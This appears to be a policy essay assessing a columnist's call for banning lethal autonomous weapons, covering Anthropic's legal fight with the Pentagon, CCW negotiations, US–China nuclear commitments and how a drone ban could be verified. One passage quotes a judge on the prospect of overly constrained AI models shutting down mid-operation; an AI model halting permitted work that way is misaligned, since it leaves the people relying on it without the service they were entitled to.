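It is less clear that Kluth's fear applies to the restriction in dispute. The district court found that the limit on autonomous warfare was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude, and the monitoring on the military version could not block anything. The company also did not oppose all automation. Michael told Pirate Wires that it had been open to using AI in missile defence. The harder disagreement was over weapons such as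 swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles, to which the military wants to give more autonomy, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. It refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of its vulnerability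 to threats such as spying or sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent, in which Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't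 count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not acted by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

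Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that objects, and neither had to decide whether a machine should ever kill without permission. Even a final victory for Anthropic would do little to keep humans in the loop, since the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised these concerns.

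## His case for a ban and for bringing China along

Kluth wanted governments themselves to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In two sentences of his March 2024 column, he notes that the United States is among the countries opposing a ban and says it should instead support one and get China, then others, to do the same.

Kluth leaves out most of what a negotiator would need, including whether the ban would cover building these weapons or only using them, who would check compliance, and what Washington could offer Beijing in return. He also doesn't say what would happen to automated air defences, which he seems willing to keep.

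The order he suggests is sensible, though. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (the expert Kluth relies on) find that agreements are easier to reach when fewer countries have to join. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could often take the lead on an agreement and make it easier for other countries to follow. Lamberth and Scharre think the United States and China could have a similar influence on military AI.

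### The American record

Kluth thought the United States had led partly by good example. He cited the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for launch decisions, and noted that neither Russia nor China had made a similar declaration. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the United States was the first of the five formal nuclear powers to do so. The promise is broader than Kluth's summary. It covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, which include the warnings and advice a president receives as well as the launch.

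Kluth's other example is the political declaration on military AI that Washington issued in 2023, which 52 countries had endorsed by the time he wrote. It calls for safeguards on autonomous weapons, but he complains that it doesn't call for a ban. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the original draft told governments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version doesn't refer to nuclear weapons at all, which Kluth doesn't mention. So the 52 endorsements don't add support to the nuclear promise.

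### What the CCW was trying to do

Kluth writes that the CCW "has been trying to prohibit autonomous killer robots outright", which is misleading. The CCW's members decide by consensus, so it can't pursue a ban that some of them oppose. When Kluth wrote, they had been discussing autonomous weapons for about ten years without agreeing to negotiate anything. Some wanted an outright ban, while others wanted to prohibit certain weapons and regulate the rest.

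He also makes China's position sound simpler than it was. In 2018 Chinese diplomats told the CCW that they supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. But China defined these weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop after activation and that would kill indiscriminately, among other conditions. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. Getting China to support "a ban" might be fairly easy, but it would be hard to agree on a definition that covers the drones China wants.

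The CCW has already banned a weapon in advance, through a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre consider the protocol a success and add that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces have come to rely on it. However, blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons didn't.

Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. The CCW only restricted them, so the governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one outside that treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Lamberth and Scharre count that ban as a success too, which is some evidence against Kluth's later view that a nuclear ban can't work without the nuclear powers. But the ban has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it.

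### Nuclear agreement in 2024

In November 2024, eight months after the column, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made a similar commitment two years earlier, and Kluth had noted that China had not. The agreement gives some support to his idea that Beijing might follow a good American example.

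The agreement offers only limited support, because China probably gave up very little by promising not to do something it apparently didn't want to do anyway. Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, calls it encouraging but nonbinding. He wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decision-making on nuclear weapons.

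Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems, and that limits usually succeed when the weapon isn't especially valuable. They use this to explain why most countries have given up chemical weapons, while nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, remain. Autonomous drones look useful to nearly every army, so China's willingness to make the nuclear promise is little evidence of whether it would give up drones.

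### The United States moves away from a ban

As far as is known, the Trump administration has not gone back on the nuclear promise. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. American policy on other weapons has moved away from what Kluth wanted.

A January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI faster apparently removed the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It isn't clear how much this changed in practice, since the Congressional Research Service still described the Pentagon's directive as including that standard in April.

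Congress has not restored a strict rule. Duncan reports in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the toughest limits that Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had proposed for the annual defence bill. The bill directs the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of AI and autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. A commander can be responsible for a swarm without approving any of its strikes, so this falls well short of requiring a human in the loop.

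The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines from killing without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Science Diplomat reported that month that Washington had suggested a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

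On 21 November the members agreed to start developing rules, with a text due by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of another two years' delay. Both reactions are understandable. The members had never before agreed to draft rules, but the text may end up weak because any of the treaty's 128 countries can block a deal.

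The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. If both schedules hold, the United States will have a command built around these weapons before the CCW finishes its draft. Activists say armed forces have already used drones that strike independently, though only in a few cases. Armies may come to depend on these weapons before 2028, and the advantage of banning them early would then be lost.

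### What China wants from talks

China published a global action plan on AI in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this as a sign that Beijing strongly prefers international controls, because it intends to ignore them while its rivals obey. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes a government that distrusts arms control and would see any limit on its AI as a form of it. This distrust comes partly from a belief that arms negotiations weakened the Soviet Union. China also never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements within nine months.

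These accounts can be reconciled. China's 2025 proposals were about cooperation, sharing technology and setting up institutions, none of which requires it to give up a weapon. China could support that kind of international governance and still resist the ban Kluth wants.

Before Trump met Xi in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they could at least tell each other how they thought AI might cause nuclear escalation. This would have built on the Lima agreement without requiring either side to disarm. In *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, Feng (2026) is more suspicious of such meetings, arguing that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat of ending it, to get changes in American policy.

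In *Even nuclear experts are at a loss right now*, Kluth (2025) credited Trump with understanding that nuclear talks now had to include China as well as Russia, but was unsure whether the Chinese and Russian leaders would take part. He didn't mention the Lima agreement or autonomous weapons, and he doesn't seem to have returned to his proposed ban since.

The three leaders did meet, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said the declaration wouldn't force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since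 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg object mainly that China would cheat while America complied. They argue that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese organisations didn't comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while the cheating side went on learning.

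Dodge and Hochberg also think nobody could inspect AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and there is no stock of weapons to count. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it. They would rather use export controls to keep chips, software and expertise from China.

The inspection argument is a good one against limits on AI in general, but Kluth wanted to ban only machines that kill without permission. Whether anyone can inspect a language model has little bearing on whether they can inspect a drone.

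Their worry about cheating does apply to his ban. Their evidence that China in particular would cheat comes mostly from trade, so it is weaker than they suggest, but a treaty shouldn't depend on everyone's good faith. A country that obeyed the ban while its enemy cheated could also be at a serious disadvantage, because the enemy could disable its drones by jamming the radio link they need for human approval, but fully autonomous drones would keep working without one.

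### Inspecting a drone and inspecting a launch system

An inspector checking compliance with a ban couldn't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs an operator's approval before it fires. Two drones at an air base could have the same airframe, camera and chip, and only one might need that approval. The inspector would have to read the software, and the hosts might refuse because the code could also show an enemy how to defeat the drone.

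If a country lets an inspector read a drone's software and she finds nothing wrong, technicians could install different software that evening. Lamberth and Scharre think inspections will remain a weak option until somebody solves this problem. One solution is a device on each drone that reports any change to its code, but a routine update on the eve of a war could then look like a violation and make the crisis worse. Another is to build the approval step into a chip that nobody can rewrite, though the inspector would still have to worry about drones in hangars she hasn't seen.

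Combat would provide some evidence too. If drones kept choosing new targets after jamming had cut them off from their operators, they would probably be autonomous. This could still be ambiguous, because a person may have approved a target before the drone lost contact and finished the attack alone.

An inspector would find the Lima promise harder to check. She would need access to the nuclear command system, which governments keep secret partly because an enemy who understood it might be able to disable it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, according to Shanahan, and AI in ordinary intelligence systems could also influence the president's decision. She couldn't learn much from the system's behaviour either, since it might never launch anything. Lin also treats verification as a challenge for international agreements in this area, and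 Lamberth and Scharre give limits on AI in nuclear command as an example of something an adversary probably couldn't observe.

But the nuclear promise needs less checking, because governments usually have little reason to break it. AI Frontiers argues that leaders don't want to give up this decision, and that argument applies whether or not anyone is watching them. The main exception is a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders first, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter. Governments would be tempted to break a drone ban much more often, since any army facing heavy jamming would gain from cheating. Kluth's ban would therefore depend on inspection far more than the Lima promise does, though it would be somewhat easier to inspect.

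### Limits that might work

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating things that outsiders can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones rather than only those with autonomous software. Cold War treaties similarly prohibited whole classes of missiles because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would largely solve the problem of checking drones' software, but after Ukraine it is hard to imagine any major army agreeing to it.

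Rules about behaviour are more realistic. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, including how an armed one might signal that it is about to escalate. The model is the 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea. Under such an agreement, either navy could see whether the other's ships were following the rules without reading their code. It could make an accidental war less likely, though it wouldn't stop machines from killing without permission.

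Controlling chips would help less with drones. Training the largest AI models takes enormous computing power, so export controls can keep some countries from building them. Running a trained model takes much less, and a drone that recognises tanks doesn't need one of the largest models.

Some people think diplomacy can achieve more than this. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that rival states have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation. The ozone and disease examples are not very close to AI weapons, because no country expected to give up a military advantage by cooperating on them. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments, so that Washington never has to hold back while a competitor doesn't.

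An agreement need not leave countries that comply with it defenseless against those that cheat. Before ratifying the 1925 ban on poison gas in war, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The United States could attach the same condition to a ban on autonomous weapons. If legal and illegal drones differ only in their software, it could change its own drones quickly after catching another country cheating.

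This would work only if the United States had kept developing and testing the software, so a ban on use would be much safer than a ban on development. The United States would also have to detect the cheating before losing too many battles. The same reasoning makes the argument in Geneva over a binding text somewhat less important. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that countries comply mostly because they fear others will respond in kind.
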